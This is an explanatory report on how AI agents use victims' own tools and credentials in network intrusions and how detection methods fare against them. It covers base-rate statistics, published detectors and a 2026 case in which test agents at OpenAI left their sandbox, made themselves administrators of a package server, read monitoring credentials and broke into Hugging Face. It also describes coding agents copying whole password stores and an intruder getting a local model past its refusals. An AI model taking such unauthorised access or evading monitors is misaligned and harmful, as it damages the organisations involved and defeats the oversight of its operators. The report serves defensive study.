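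GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. At that price, an attacker could treat a failed attempt as a minor expense.

Three conditions of the test helped the models. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not describe what an ordinary customer could get them to do. A setup error gave them more initial access than the institute intended, and nobody was defending the network.

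The absence of defenders matters most for the choice of tools, because on an unwatched network the stealth of built-in tools gives no advantage over a noisy custom program. The test is therefore strong evidence that an agent can find its own way through a fairly secure network, but poor evidence about which tools it would choose if someone were looking for it.

Attackers may seldom need an agent that can get through a network as secure as this one. Those in the ten-hour breach and the JadePuffer case did not need a new flaw, and others have little reason to try anything harder while old flaws and forgotten passwords remain common.

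### Do agents need the built-in tools?

Agents might favour tools that are already present because those are quick to use and the agents know the documentation. But a model that can write software on demand might need the victim's tools less than a person does. The table describes the five most detailed real cases.

| Case | How much the agent did | What the attacker brought or made | What the agent used from the victim |
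|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | 80–90% of the tactical work | Public security tools, exploits, coordinating software | Passwords and certificates |
| July operator | Some attacks without help | Public exploit tools | Almost nothing, as it rarely got in |
| Ten-hour breach | Most of the execution | AI-written scripts | Passwords, keys, build system, AI services |
| JadePuffer | Apparently every step once started | Scripts, later a compiled program | Default and stored credentials, database functions |
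| UAT-10147 | "Semi-autonomous" work | Custom malware, open-source tools | Little that stands out |

Both expectations are partly right because they apply to different things. An agent that lacks a tool can often write one, but it has to obtain a valid password from somewhere or find a flaw that makes the password unnecessary. In all three known cases where agents got well inside a network, they relied on credentials as well as code.

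Attackers may still need a credential even when they exploit a new flaw. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first case in which it believes an attacker used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. A criminal group planned to use the exploit on a large scale to bypass two-factor authentication on a popular administration tool. The exploit still required a valid username and password.

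Attackers have shifted towards custom code, which now takes very little effort to write, as JadePuffer's 600 pieces of code suggest. Guru and colleagues found similar evidence when they studied misuse at Anthropic. More than two-thirds of the banned accounts in their study had used a model to develop attack tools. But many of those users may have wanted a tool they could run themselves, which is different from an agent deciding that it needs one.

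AI may also make custom code harder for defenders to recognise. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes malware that uses a model to rewrite or disguise its code, so that it no longer matches the copy defenders have on file. Google considers much of this experimental. A new program is also still unfamiliar to defenders, so an intruder who wants to look like an administrator has as much reason as before to use the administrator's tools.

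In practice the two options overlap. JadePuffer's scripts were custom code, but they ran in a programming language already on the server. Barr-Smith and colleagues would probably count this as living off the land, because their test is whether a malicious program used a legitimate tool. A stricter rule, that the intruder must bring no code, would exclude it and nearly all the published agent cases. Agents write small scripts so readily that the stricter rule may soon be useless for describing them.

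PromptSpy, an Android backdoor, also combines malware that an attacker has to supply with tools already on the device. Once on a phone, it sends a description of the screen to one of Google's models, which selects what to press. The malware needs few special functions for controlling other apps because it uses the phone's own menus and buttons. Google Threat Intelligence Group found no app containing PromptSpy on Google's official store.

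The published cases probably understate how often directed agents live off the land. UAT-10147 and the operator whom Unit 42 exposed in July both left their own files open to strangers, and attackers that careless may well prefer noisy methods. Victims of ransomware also know they were attacked. An operator whose agent logs in with a valid password, uses an administrator's tools and leaves quietly is much less likely to be written about. Volt Typhoon works that way, and nothing in these cases suggests that an agent could not.

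Once inside, directed agents seem most likely to use credentials they find and code they write for the task. Public security tools matter most earlier, when an agent is looking for a way in. How much an agent uses built-in tools after it gets in depends on the victim and on what its operator has supplied, and there is too little evidence to estimate the amount.

### When the victim's own AI is the tool

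AI software already on the victim's system complicates the comparison further, because it is a built-in tool that can write custom code. It can also read documents and suggest next steps. Attackers have used AI services in victims' cloud accounts, and researchers have shown that smaller models on victims' own machines could be used too.

In the ten-hour breach, the attacker used stolen cloud keys to reach the victim's AI services and ran further stages of the attack through them. The victim paid for the computing, and the requests to its models looked like ordinary business. As Unit 42 points out, attackers can use this method both to save money and to hide. Hiding matters more to an attacker who could compromise a whole network for $50, but the savings grow with the scale of the operation.

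Some attackers steal access to AI services for the computing itself. Richard Emerson of Unit 42 describes thefts that could leave victims with millions of dollars in charges, and he sees signs that attackers have begun to use stolen access to train malicious models. JadePuffer's agent also searched its first server for keys to commercial AI services. Clark notes that an agent running on stolen access costs its operator almost nothing.

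This can happen even to a company that doesn't use AI services. The trade publication SecurityBrief reports a case from Google in which an intruder used an exposed access token to enter a company's cloud account and switched on AI services there. The intruder then set up software for accessing the models and tried to have the account's limits on graphics processors raised.

Unit 42 recommends that companies treat AI as core infrastructure by listing every model service, key and connection, giving each one as few permissions as possible, capping its usage, and keeping detailed logs. The list would not have helped in Google's case, because the services were not there until the intruder turned them on. Limits on who can enable a service or raise a quota would have been more relevant.

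Models that run on a company's own machines raise a different problem, since no outside provider can watch for abuse or cancel a key. *Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, demonstrates an attack program that found a small open model on the target machine and had it write the working parts of the attack. The resulting code secretly deleted files from a dataset being used to train another model.

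The demonstration was preliminary and used only one family of models, which the researchers had prepared for. A real intruder would not know in advance which model, if any, the victim had installed. Oesch and colleagues think this uncertainty helps defenders, though the advantage may shrink as attackers learn how different models respond.

They also argue that a model's safety training can protect the organisation that runs it. Their small model at first refused an openly malicious request, though they later got it to comply. On their scale, a machine with no local model is immune to this kind of attack, a well-trained model offers some resistance, and an "uncensored" model, altered to remove its refusals, offers none. A company that installs an uncensored model for harmless reasons therefore leaves intruders a tool that is less likely to refuse them.

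The model did not refuse individual steps that looked like normal system administration, and living off the land consists mostly of such steps. Safety training will therefore be more effective against a request for an obvious weapon than against a request to find some files and delete them.

Oesch and colleagues propose six further protections:

- a filter that logs prompts and blocks suspicious ones
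- a similar filter for the model's output
- alerts for unusual use, such as a sudden run of requests for code
- limits on which tools the model can operate
- a setting that turns off code generation for people who do not need it
- shared rules for recognising abuse, which defenders everywhere could contribute to

They did not test any of these. The output filter would block generated code that uses tools such as PowerShell, which many administrators want a model to write. Turning off code generation for everyone else looks less disruptive. Speaking to IT Brew, Piazza suggested something similar to the two filters, comparing them to the firewalls that companies already put in front of their websites.

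The November 2026 study by Fleshman and Lucas is about AI models that people may not know they have. Google's Chrome now includes a small model, Gemini Nano, for tasks such as summarising pages, and Microsoft offers built-in models in Edge and on some Windows computers. Fleshman and Lucas consider an intruder who already controls an ordinary user's account and wants help searching the machine without contacting an outside AI service.

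In a test set of 500 files, half of which contained credentials, the browser's model flagged 93% of the files that did. About a third of the files it flagged were false alarms, partly because the researchers had chosen harmless files that looked suspicious. With more ordinary files for comparison, that share fell to a tenth. An intruder could tolerate either rate, since checking a few extra files takes little time.

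The model was less reliable in the simulated operation, which involved finding a password, opening an archive and setting aside the file with a private key. Without a plan from the researchers, its success rate fell to 60%. When it had a plan, most failures came from misreading the password in a photograph. The model eventually read it correctly, but by then had too few steps left to finish.

The operation was a single scenario on one laptop, and the researchers supplied the photograph. Fleshman and Lucas expect the error rate to fall, because the model's makers have every reason to make it better at reading and acting on what it reads, and those improvements would also help an intruder.

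Google does not treat access to the model as a security boundary, because Chrome is not meant to stop attackers who can already run programs as the user. When Fleshman reported weaknesses in a check that Chrome makes before downloading the model, Google marked the report "Won't Fix". Google's reasoning is defensible, because such an attacker can already read the user's files, but it leaves each organisation to decide what to do about the model.

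Chrome gives organisations four settings that affect access to the model, all off by default. Fleshman and Lucas found that only the two that govern the model itself blocked its use completely. The other two restrict developer functions but leave another way to reach the model. Turning the model off also disables legitimate features and any internal applications that depend on them, so Fleshman and Lucas recommend turning it off where nobody needs it and otherwise treating it with the same care as PowerShell.

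They also want browser makers to show users when the model is running, as browsers already do for the camera and microphone, and to let organisations see which sites use it and how often. Neither change would stop an intruder, but a company could find out that someone was using a model it never asked for.

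## How are human intruders who use legitimate tools detected, and how often are they missed?

Defenders catch these intruders mainly by noticing that someone is using an ordinary tool in an unusual way, at an unusual time or from an unusual account. They often miss the intrusion, but nobody knows what share they miss, because undiscovered intrusions aren't counted. US government testers who break into networks with built-in tools report that defenders rarely detect them.

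### The main methods

Every method relies on telemetry, the records of activity that security software collects from machines, networks and accounts. The methods differ in what they look for in those records.

A signature is a stored description of something known to be malicious, such as a particular file or a pattern in network traffic. Feng and Sakurai (2025) write in *Network Intrusion Detection* that signatures detect known attacks accurately and with few false alarms. Signatures are much less useful against living off the land, because a built-in tool is the same file whoever runs it. Defenders can write signatures for particular commands instead, but CISA warned in 2024 that intruders evade these by writing the same command differently.

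A behavioural rule flags a suspicious action, regardless of which file performs it. One of CISA's examples is a word processor starting a scripting shell, which ordinary documents seldom cause. Such a rule works if its writer can anticipate what an intruder will do and employees rarely do the same thing. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), drawing on experience at Google, reports that a loose rule gives analysts too many false alarms, while a strict one misses variants of the same attack. Even a well-balanced rule goes out of date as the network changes.

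A baseline is a record of normal activity that defenders compare with new activity. For an administrator, it might include the tools she uses, the hours she works and the machines she connects to. Baselines can reveal a stolen password even when the thief breaks no rule, because the thief is unlikely to behave exactly like the owner. But normal behaviour has to be steady enough to learn, and the learning period has to be free of intruders. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), warned that an attacker could gradually teach such a system to accept his activity as ordinary. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, in *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026), point out that some attackers are already inside when a company installs its detector, which then learns their activity as normal, so they may not need to teach it deliberately.

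Correlation means combining signals that are too weak to act on separately. Feng and Sakurai note that each stage of an attack can look harmless in isolation, and CISA found that living off the land rarely leaves a single telltale sign. Some newer detectors therefore build a provenance graph, a map that links each program to the files it touched and the network connections it opened. To correlate signals, defenders need records that they can match across systems and that still exist when needed. The records are often gone by then, because many systems overwrite old logs when storage runs out and some incidents take up to 18 months to discover.

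A decoy is a fake account, file or server that no employee has any reason to use. Almost anyone who touches one is either an intruder or someone who reached it by mistake, so decoys produce few false alarms. They detect only intruders who find them and believe they are real. An intruder who already has a valid password and knows which server he wants may never encounter one.

In threat hunting, people search the records for intruders who have set off no alarm. A hunter might suspect that someone has copied the password database, for example, and look for traces of this. Hunting can find what the automatic methods miss, but it takes skilled people's time and is limited to what the organisation has recorded.

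### What the agencies found in 2024

In February 2024, CISA and other US agencies, with partners in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, published *Identifying and Mitigating Living Off the Land Techniques*. They based the guide on investigations, work with industry and exercises by their own red teams.

The agencies found that many organisations kept the default logging settings, which recorded too little to tell an intruder from an administrator. Some suppliers charged extra for detailed logs, and some malicious activity appears only in those, so customers who didn't pay for them could have no record of an intruder.

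Many of the organisations that CISA's red teams tested also had no baselines, so their analysts could not tell which activity was abnormal. The agencies attributed this partly to how organisations divide the work. Security staff often worked separately from the IT staff who knew what activity was normal, and in large organisations an investigation could take several months while the intruder gained more access.

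Other organisations had plenty of alerts but had not adjusted their tools to suppress the useless ones. Vulnerability scanners and automated maintenance accounts constantly perform highly privileged actions that look suspicious. Unless someone labels this activity as expected, the alerts it triggers overwhelm triage, the work of deciding which alerts to investigate.

CISA's red teams frequently used publicly known living-off-the-land techniques at every stage from running commands to stealing credentials, "with network defenders rarely detecting their activity". This is probably the best available evidence on how often such intruders go unnoticed, because testers know about the break-ins that nobody detects. The evidence is still rough, since the agencies reporting it give no count and the tests covered federal civilian agencies and organisations that had asked to be tested, which may not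 be typical.

The agencies do not appear to have revised the guide. Its version history lists only the original, and the Australian edition, which credits CISA as lead author, still carried its February 2024 date in July 2026. The agencies published a companion guide, *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, which CISA announced on 21 August 2024. Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) led the work, and agencies from Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the Netherlands joined it.

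The second guide mostly covers which records to collect first and how long to keep them. In it, ASD's ACSC and its partners are also more hopeful about detecting Volt Typhoon. They write that the group's behaviour would look abnormal compared with a victim's usual activity, and that defenders could use that difference to detect it. This is compatible with the red teams' experience, since an organisation with no baseline has nothing to compare the behaviour with.

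### Why most alerts are false

Malicious events are so rare that even a good detector working from good records produces far more false alerts than real ones, because it wrongly flags a small share of a very large number of harmless events. Statisticians call the mistake of ignoring this rarity the base-rate fallacy.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's computers launch ten million programs a day and that an intruder is responsible for ten of those launches. A detector that catches 90% of the malicious launches and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would produce 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones a day, so fewer than one alert in a thousand would be real.

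The general formula is:

share of alerts that are real = (M × c) ÷ (M × c + H × f)

Here M is the number of malicious launches, H the number of harmless ones, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate. H is about a million times larger than M, so the result depends almost entirely on f. A perfect catch rate would add one true alert a day and leave all 10,000 false ones. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could flag only nine harmless launches a day, fewer than one in a million.

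Axelsson made the same argument for a small office with a million log records and two intrusions a day. With a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, 66% of alerts would be correct if the detector caught every malicious event, and 58% if it caught only 70% of them. With a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, about 2% of alerts would be correct even if the detector caught every malicious event. Based on studies of people who run power stations and factories, he thought most operators would stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings were false.

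Combining signals can greatly reduce false alerts. The company could add a second detector with the same error rates and investigate only the launches that both detectors flag. If their errors are independent, the chance that both flag a harmless launch is one in a million. Analysts would then receive about 10 false alerts a day and would still see, on average, 8.1 of the 10 malicious launches.

The table shows how much of this gain depends on the two detectors making independent mistakes. In the third and fourth rows, the second detector repeats some of the first one's mistakes.

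| Arrangement | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Both must flag, independent errors | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
| Both must flag, second repeats 1% of the first's false alarms | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |
| Both must flag, second repeats half of them | 8.1 | 5,000 | 0.16% |
| Either one is enough, independent errors | 9.9 | 20,000 | 0.05% |

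Real signals are rarely independent. When a server fails at night, the administrator on call may log in at an unusual hour, connect to a machine she doesn't normally use and run a repair tool she hasn't used for months. This produces three signals with one innocent cause. A company-wide software update can also trigger several signals at once on thousands of machines. If half the false alarms have shared causes, the second detector does little to reduce them.

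The illustration is too pessimistic in one respect, because defenders don't need to catch every malicious launch. If all ten belong to one intruder, a detector that catches only 20% of them has an 89% chance of catching at least one, provided that its misses are independent. A company may therefore do better with a detector that misses most launches but is nearly always right when it raises an alert than with a more sensitive one that analysts have learned to ignore. However, analysts learn little from a single alert about where else the intruder has been.

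### What published detectors achieve

Researchers have built many detectors for this kind of activity. *SENTINEL* (Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that reads Windows commands. The detector examines each command's meaning and its individual characters, so that odd spelling or encoding is less likely to hide the command's purpose. It also examines the surrounding commands. The researchers collected 7,049 commands, 436 of them malicious. On the data set aside for validation, the detector caught 81.8% of malicious commands at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, close to the figures in the illustration.

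The detector was also tested on 100 commands that were not used in training. Half came from published accounts of Volt Typhoon, and half were legitimate uses of the same tools. The detector caught 94% of the malicious commands but wrongly flagged 10% of the legitimate ones. The hard part of detection is telling an intruder from an administrator who is using the same tool, and a 10% error rate on administrators' ordinary work would be too high for a company to accept.

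Google's system, which Momeni and colleagues describe, runs on a real company's network. A deliberately loose rule flags anything that might be suspicious, and a small trained model then discards most of it. For living off the land, the rule cuts about 6 billion recorded events a day to 2,000, and the model cuts those to fewer than one. After the system merges duplicates, analysts receive about one case a week (0.15 a day).

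That large reduction doesn't measure accuracy, because Google's engineers set the model's threshold partly to produce as many cases as the analysts can handle. They tested the model on a year of past investigations, which can't include intrusions that nobody noticed. Their long-run results also leave out the living-off-the-land detector, which was too new.

There is, however, a year's comparison for a related detector, which looks for commands that hand control of a machine to someone outside. A version that Google trained only once raised 150 alerts, of which 43 were real. A version retrained daily on the analysts' verdicts raised 83, of which 53 were real. That is nearly two-thirds, far more than the illustration would suggest, and much of this accuracy seems to come from the analysts' corrections.

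Xiao and colleagues, who work at Chinese universities and at Tencent, tested five published provenance-graph detectors on data from Tencent's customers and on test machines. On one Windows test machine, one detector found 42 of 44 malicious items but wrongly flagged 2,821 harmless ones, about 12% of the total. Another wrongly flagged only about three but found just one of the 44.

The five detectors did poorly on average against two real attacks, scoring 61% on one and 57% on the other, although the best detector scored above 90% on both. The score is how often a detector ranks a malicious item as more suspicious than a harmless one, so guessing would score 50%. At least some of the attacks in the study involved malware, and an intruder who brought none would probably have been harder to find.

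### Why laboratory results overstate field performance

Malicious activity is far too common in most test data to be realistic. In Shoeb and colleagues' collection, about one command in 16 was malicious, compared with one launch in a million in the illustration. A program that labeled every command harmless would be 94% accurate on it. In the same study, two simpler models with accuracy above 98% caught only 50% and 58% of the malicious Volt Typhoon commands.

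Small tests also can't measure small error rates. Shoeb and colleagues' validation data contained roughly 990 harmless commands, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% amounts to a single mistake, and one more would have doubled the rate. They acknowledge that nobody has tested the system on a large company's records, and that about a quarter of the malicious test commands resemble ones in the training data.

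Some test data make detection easier than it is in practice. In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) re-ran several detectors on four widely used datasets from a US defence research exercise. They compared the detectors with a simple list of the program names and locations seen in training, treating anything not on the list as suspicious. The list matched or beat the trained detectors on the key measures of alerting.

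This result matters especially for living off the land. A list of familiar programs can catch an intruder who brings an unfamiliar one or runs a built-in tool on a machine where nobody has used it before, but not one who uses the tools that administrators run there every day. A detector whose high score comes mostly from spotting new names may therefore do badly against intruders who use only familiar tools.

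Some researchers have also used test results to design the detector. They looked at the results before choosing the threshold above which it raises an alert, or the best version of the model. A company installing the detector would not have those results. Guerra and colleagues made both choices using earlier data.

Even a threshold that was chosen honestly may become unsuitable over time. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) points out that a near-perfect score doesn't tell an operator how often the detector will raise an alert or whether its threshold will still suit a longer period of use. Xiao and colleagues found that when customers' normal activity kept changing, three of the five detectors had false alarm rates above 23% with no attack under way. Their remedy lowered the rate from about 25% to about 10%, which is still a hundred times the rate in the illustration.

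Part of the reason is that real users are less predictable than the people in an exercise. For over 96% of programs in one of the standard datasets, less than a fifth of the records were of a kind not seen before. On a real machine, this was true of only about 65% of programs, and about 20% had only unfamiliar activity. A detector's average ranking score also fell by 27% when the researchers trained it on one machine and tested it on another, and by 38% when they switched between Windows and Linux.

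### What the methods assume about people

Most of these methods assume that the intruder or employee is human. This assumption is easiest to see in the lists of warning signs that the agencies recommend and in the limits that researchers set on their detectors.

- People work at a human pace. A high volume of access attempts is therefore a warning sign in the August 2024 guide. Shoeb and colleagues' detector looks for connected steps among at most five commands within an hour, so it cannot link steps that an intruder takes days apart.
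- People keep hours. The same guide treats a login at night, on a holiday or during the account owner's leave as suspicious.
- Each person has one body and normally one account. Simultaneous logins from distant cities suggest a stolen password, and so does one network address that tries to log in as several users.
- People have stable jobs and habits. CISA expects that an ordinary office worker will never open a command prompt, and that an administrator will keep to a known set of tools and machines.
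- Software that acts without a person is predictable. CISA advises defenders to define the times, machines and accounts that each automated system should touch, and to treat departures from them as a warning.
- Intruders have limited attention. A decoy works better on someone who can't examine everything closely, and hunters rely on intruders to make mistakes or leave traces they forgot to remove.
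- Defenders have limited attention too. Google sets its threshold by how many cases its analysts can investigate, and Axelsson's argument rests on how many false alarms a person will put up with before ignoring the real one.

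## Would the same methods catch an agent?

Existing methods detect agents, at least noisy ones. In the summer of 2026, ordinary monitoring produced signals at OpenAI and Hugging Face while agents were active there, and much of the delay arose because people explained a signal away or did not learn that it was urgent. The methods look weaker against an organisation's own agent, which has a valid login and a good reason to be on the network.

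### The alerts at OpenAI and Hugging Face

An internal team at OpenAI first saw signs of a problem around 26 May, two weeks after the first note appeared on the message board. The team noticed an agent using the board and other agents reaching the internet without permission, but the board stayed up for almost six more weeks.

On 26 June, agents made themselves administrators of the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which succeed. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and understood that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

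The agents continued until their traffic brought the server down on 4 July. An alert on 5 July led responders to discover an administrator-level takeover, and OpenAI took the server offline later that day. Incident-response leaders still did not know about the message board, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. Testing resumed on 7 July.

Agents were back on the internet a few minutes after midnight on 8 July. OpenAI dates its next alert to 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eleven and a half days later, when a tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server. By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days, and the alert concerned new damage to OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring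 tool's sensors. OpenAI connected the two cases on 20 July, after responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service.

Hugging Face was quicker to detect its intrusion. Its systems first leaked confidential data to the agents at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to a language model that sorts the company's security telemetry, and to the correlation of separate signals. The notice was published on a Thursday and places the detection "earlier this week", so staff probably recognised the intrusion on Monday 13 July, or on Sunday at the earliest. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC that Monday, after the security team had cut network access, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's longer account by the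 IT company noze.

The two accounts differ on correlation. noze reports that several security tools produced signals, but that their priority stayed too low and nobody combined them while the attack was running. In its notice, Hugging Face credits correlation with finding the attack. Both can be true if the signals were combined late or without alerting anyone. Hugging Face's remedy fits that reading, since a serious signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

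The table separates the time before anyone had a signal from the time it took to act on one.

| What agents did | Time before the first known signal | Time from signal to cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Used the message board at OpenAI | About two weeks | Almost six weeks |
| Controlled OpenAI's package server | About a day | Eight days |
| Reached the internet from the rebuilt server | Eleven and a half days | Five and a half hours or more |
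| Broke into Hugging Face | Less than two and a half days | Less than two and a half days |

OpenAI had both problems at different times. In late June its tool worked but people decided not to act, and for most of July they seem to have had no alert to act on.

The decision of 27 June is easier to understand than it looks in hindsight. Responders correctly explained the alert as hacking produced by a test of hacking ability. An owner can often explain its own agents' behaviour this way, but Hugging Face had no such explanation for an unknown intruder in its systems.

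Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them, and OpenAI concedes that some could have led to an earlier response. Stopping the June run might not have been enough, though, because OpenAI restarted its tests in July even after finding that agents had taken over a server.

OpenAI now expects staff who receive an urgent alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would probably have changed the decision in June, but it will be hard to follow if most of the alerts turn out to be false.

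Much less is known about the organisations that Anthropic's models entered. Anthropic found all four incidents by searching its own transcripts and then notified those affected, so it is unclear whether any victim's monitoring had worked. Some victims may have noticed an intruder without knowing whose it was, especially the company whose system stopped responding. Anthropic did not find the January incident until August.

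### The case for familiar rules

Elastic, which sells security-monitoring software, argues that the agents took a familiar path through Hugging Face and that its customers can already switch on rules for several stages of it. The company matched about 50 existing rules to the published accounts. Most of them look for one of four outcomes:

- a program that processes data starts a command shell or a downloader
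- a program gathers stored credentials
- someone uses those credentials in an unusual way
- a new or AI-related program contacts an unusual destination

Defenders can apply these rules without knowing whether a person or an agent is responsible. That is the rules' main appeal, and it fits Piazza's view that an intruder's methods depend on the system under attack.

A panel at SANS, a security-training organisation, likewise concluded that nothing in the attack was new, though its members disagreed about how much the incident changes. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the incident a failure of security operations more than a demonstration of what AI can do. He points out that every supposedly isolated agent could reach one shared component with network access. His argument explains the message board better than the break-in, because the agents also needed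 several previously unknown flaws to break in.

Elastic's mapping doesn't test whether its rules would have caught the attack, because the company chose them after the victims had published what happened. Elastic gives no false alarm rates, and a rule that matches one stage of an intrusion may also match hundreds of harmless events a day. Elastic did replay the attack through its AI triage product, but it used mock data and does not claim to cover every variation the agents tried. Mitiga's *Hugging Face Agentic Attack* describes a similar exercise, in which that security vendor modelled the attack against its own platform and graded its own performance.

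Hugging Face already had monitoring tools, and according to noze, they produced signals. Familiar rules would therefore probably have raised alerts, as the mapping indicates, but the mapping can't show that anyone would have connected those alerts in time.

A better argument for the existing methods is that agents generate so much activity. Hugging Face recovered 7,677 actions for 11 July alone, or about one every 11 seconds, and most of the agents' attempts failed. Failures help defenders because a refused request usually leaves a record, and several of Elastic's rules search for these records.

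A noisy agent also raises the share of alerts that are real. In the earlier invented example, a detector found 9 of an intruder's 10 program launches among ten million and raised about 10,000 false alerts. Suppose an agent made 7,677 malicious launches in a day instead. The same detector would raise about 6,900 true alerts, and roughly 41% of all its alerts would be real, up from 0.09%. This overstates the benefit, because not all of the 7,677 actions were program launches and some took place on other companies' machines. With a tenth as many launches, about one alert in 15 would still be real.

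### Speed and short-lived machines

Defenders who get more alerts may still have too little time to act on them. At a briefing covered by CyberScoop, Rubin of Unit 42 said that organisations had not built their defences for attacks at machine speed. His employer sells products to address this problem, but the published cases support his point about timing. In both Unit 42's ransomware case and the Hugging Face break-in, agents gained deep access within hours, whereas CISA found that an investigation could take months.

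The weekend made this worse at Hugging Face. About 44% of the recovered actions took place on the Saturday and another 22% on the Sunday. A person who broke in on a Saturday might have needed until Monday to get that far.

Intezer's *What the Anthropic report on AI espionage means for security leaders* adds that agents' attacks produce more low-confidence alerts than a team can sort by hand. Intezer sells automated triage to solve this problem. The volume of alerts also limits the argument from noise, since thousands of weak true alerts help only if something groups them into a single case.

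Short-lived machines make that grouping harder. Hugging Face described the agents as working across "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes". A machine that exists for a few minutes has no history from which to build a baseline. The agents also sent instructions through well-known public web services, so lists of suspect addresses were of little use. According to noze, an ordinary search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken. The rest were in the logs but encoded, so investigators had to work out how to read them.

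Defenders can use AI to recover some of the lost time. Hugging Face's analysis agents went through more than 17,000 events in hours, a job the company says would usually take days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the material contained real attack code. It then switched to GLM 5.2, an openly available model that it could run on its own machines. A team that discovers this problem during an attack loses time it needs to respond.

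### Coding agents that look like intruders

Many companies now have harmless agents doing things that used to suggest a break-in. *When AI agents look like attackers*, by the security vendor Sophos, examines one week of records from customers' Windows machines in June 2026. Counted by machine, credential access made up 56.2% of the cases where Sophos' rules blocked something an AI agent had started, and running suspicious commands made up 28.8%. The most common trigger was an attempt to decrypt passwords or other credentials stored by a web browser. In the example Sophos describes, a coding agent was almost certainly just automating a browser session.

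One of OpenAI's coding agents tried to install Python from its official website using a built-in Windows tool that intruders often use for downloads, and the security software blocked it. The agent tried several variations over ten minutes, then switched to a second built-in tool, which the software also blocked. Sophos notes that changing methods after a setback used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script, but harmless agents now do it routinely.

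Rules written for people do flag agents, but here they flagged agents that were living off the land with no intruder involved. Sophos does not report how many machines were involved or what share of the alerts proved false.

*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) covers a larger set of alerts, about 16.9 million from customers of Intezer, where Fishbein works. About 73,000 of them (0.43%) were AI-related. Fishbein classed 94.1% of those as noise, 5.8% as genuine security risks and 0.02%, or roughly 15 alerts, as real attacks.

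The number of AI-related alerts is plainly growing fast, but the rate is uncertain. Fishbein's headline figure is a rise of 685% between February and June 2026. She applies it to both the number of these alerts and their share of all alerts, which can be right only if the total stayed level. Elsewhere she writes of an 18-fold increase in six months, but a rise of 685% is slightly less than eightfold. Intezer also took on customers during the period, which may account for some of the growth.

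These alerts also don't all come from agents. Fishbein includes employees signing in to ChatGPT and phishing emails that misuse the names of AI companies. The confirmed attacks she describes were phishing emails of this kind, and she attributes none to an organisation's own agent.

That finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because the attack category presumes an attacker. An agent that exceeded its permissions to finish a job would instead fall under security risks, which made up about 4,200 alerts. One agent in that group needed one stored password on a Mac and copied every password in the store to a temporary file. Another coding tool opened a tunnel from an employee's machine to the public internet. These cases look much more like the undirected use at OpenAI than the phishing emails do.

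Fishbein recommends tuning the old rules so that a developer's agent no longer sets off the most serious alarms. Several of the noisiest rules were wrong between 77% and 99% of the time, and some flagged the installer for Anthropic's desktop application as ransomware. The case for tuning is strong, but intruders already misuse legitimate AI tools, and a rule that ignores whatever a coding agent does would miss them too. Elastic therefore advises against trusting a whole tool, and recommends keeping rules about stolen credentials and unusual destinations on even for approved agents. Sophos takes a similar position because some actions are risky whoever performs them.

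### Traces that mark an agent

If investigators could tell an agent from a person, they could at least decide sooner what kind of case they had. Published investigations suggest several signs of an agent. The scripts in the JadePuffer attack contained comments explaining each step, and the agent corrected a failed login faster than a person could have. In the ten-hour ransomware case, Unit 42 found simultaneous calls to several models and structured notes that passed information between agents and sessions. The attacker had also told the agent to leave the victim an 80-page report on its security.

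Elastic lists further signs that Hugging Face's responders noticed:

- an action repeated seconds after it had already succeeded
- a skilled move followed by a malformed or pointless command
- a roundabout route that no person would choose
- search terms that mention a benchmark
- encryption keys and other working material left behind

Agents could leave investigators a lot of material to work with. HiddenLayer, an AI-security company, reports in *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* that its monitoring found two public repositories where the agents had stored files. It catalogued 547 items and retrieved 510 of them, including the agents' own tools and material taken from the victim. Dekel and Fakterman also report "distinct operational traces" in the campaigns they tracked.

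These signs differ in how long they are likely to last. Benchmark terms appeared because the agents were taking a test, so they are of little use for detecting a criminal's agent. Malformed commands and forgotten successes are faults that developers have good reason to correct. Current models tend to write explanatory comments, but any new release could change that. Running many tasks in parallel, correcting errors very quickly and leaving notes for a later session come from how agents work, so these signs may last longer. But each depends on the harness as well as the model, and harnesses change quickly too.

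A more basic limitation is that the traces reveal an agent but don't show whether it is an intruder. A developer's coding agent also writes commented scripts, leaves notes for itself and retries in seconds. The traces are valuable on a company server where no agent should be running, but on a developer's laptop they are almost no evidence of intent. For this reason, Elastic suggests using them as context for other alerts, not as grounds for blocking.

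### Decoys for agents

OpenAI is adding what it calls "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems as part of wider changes to its monitoring. It doesn't describe them or report any results, but decoys are worth trying because they need neither a baseline nor a judgement about whether the visitor is human.
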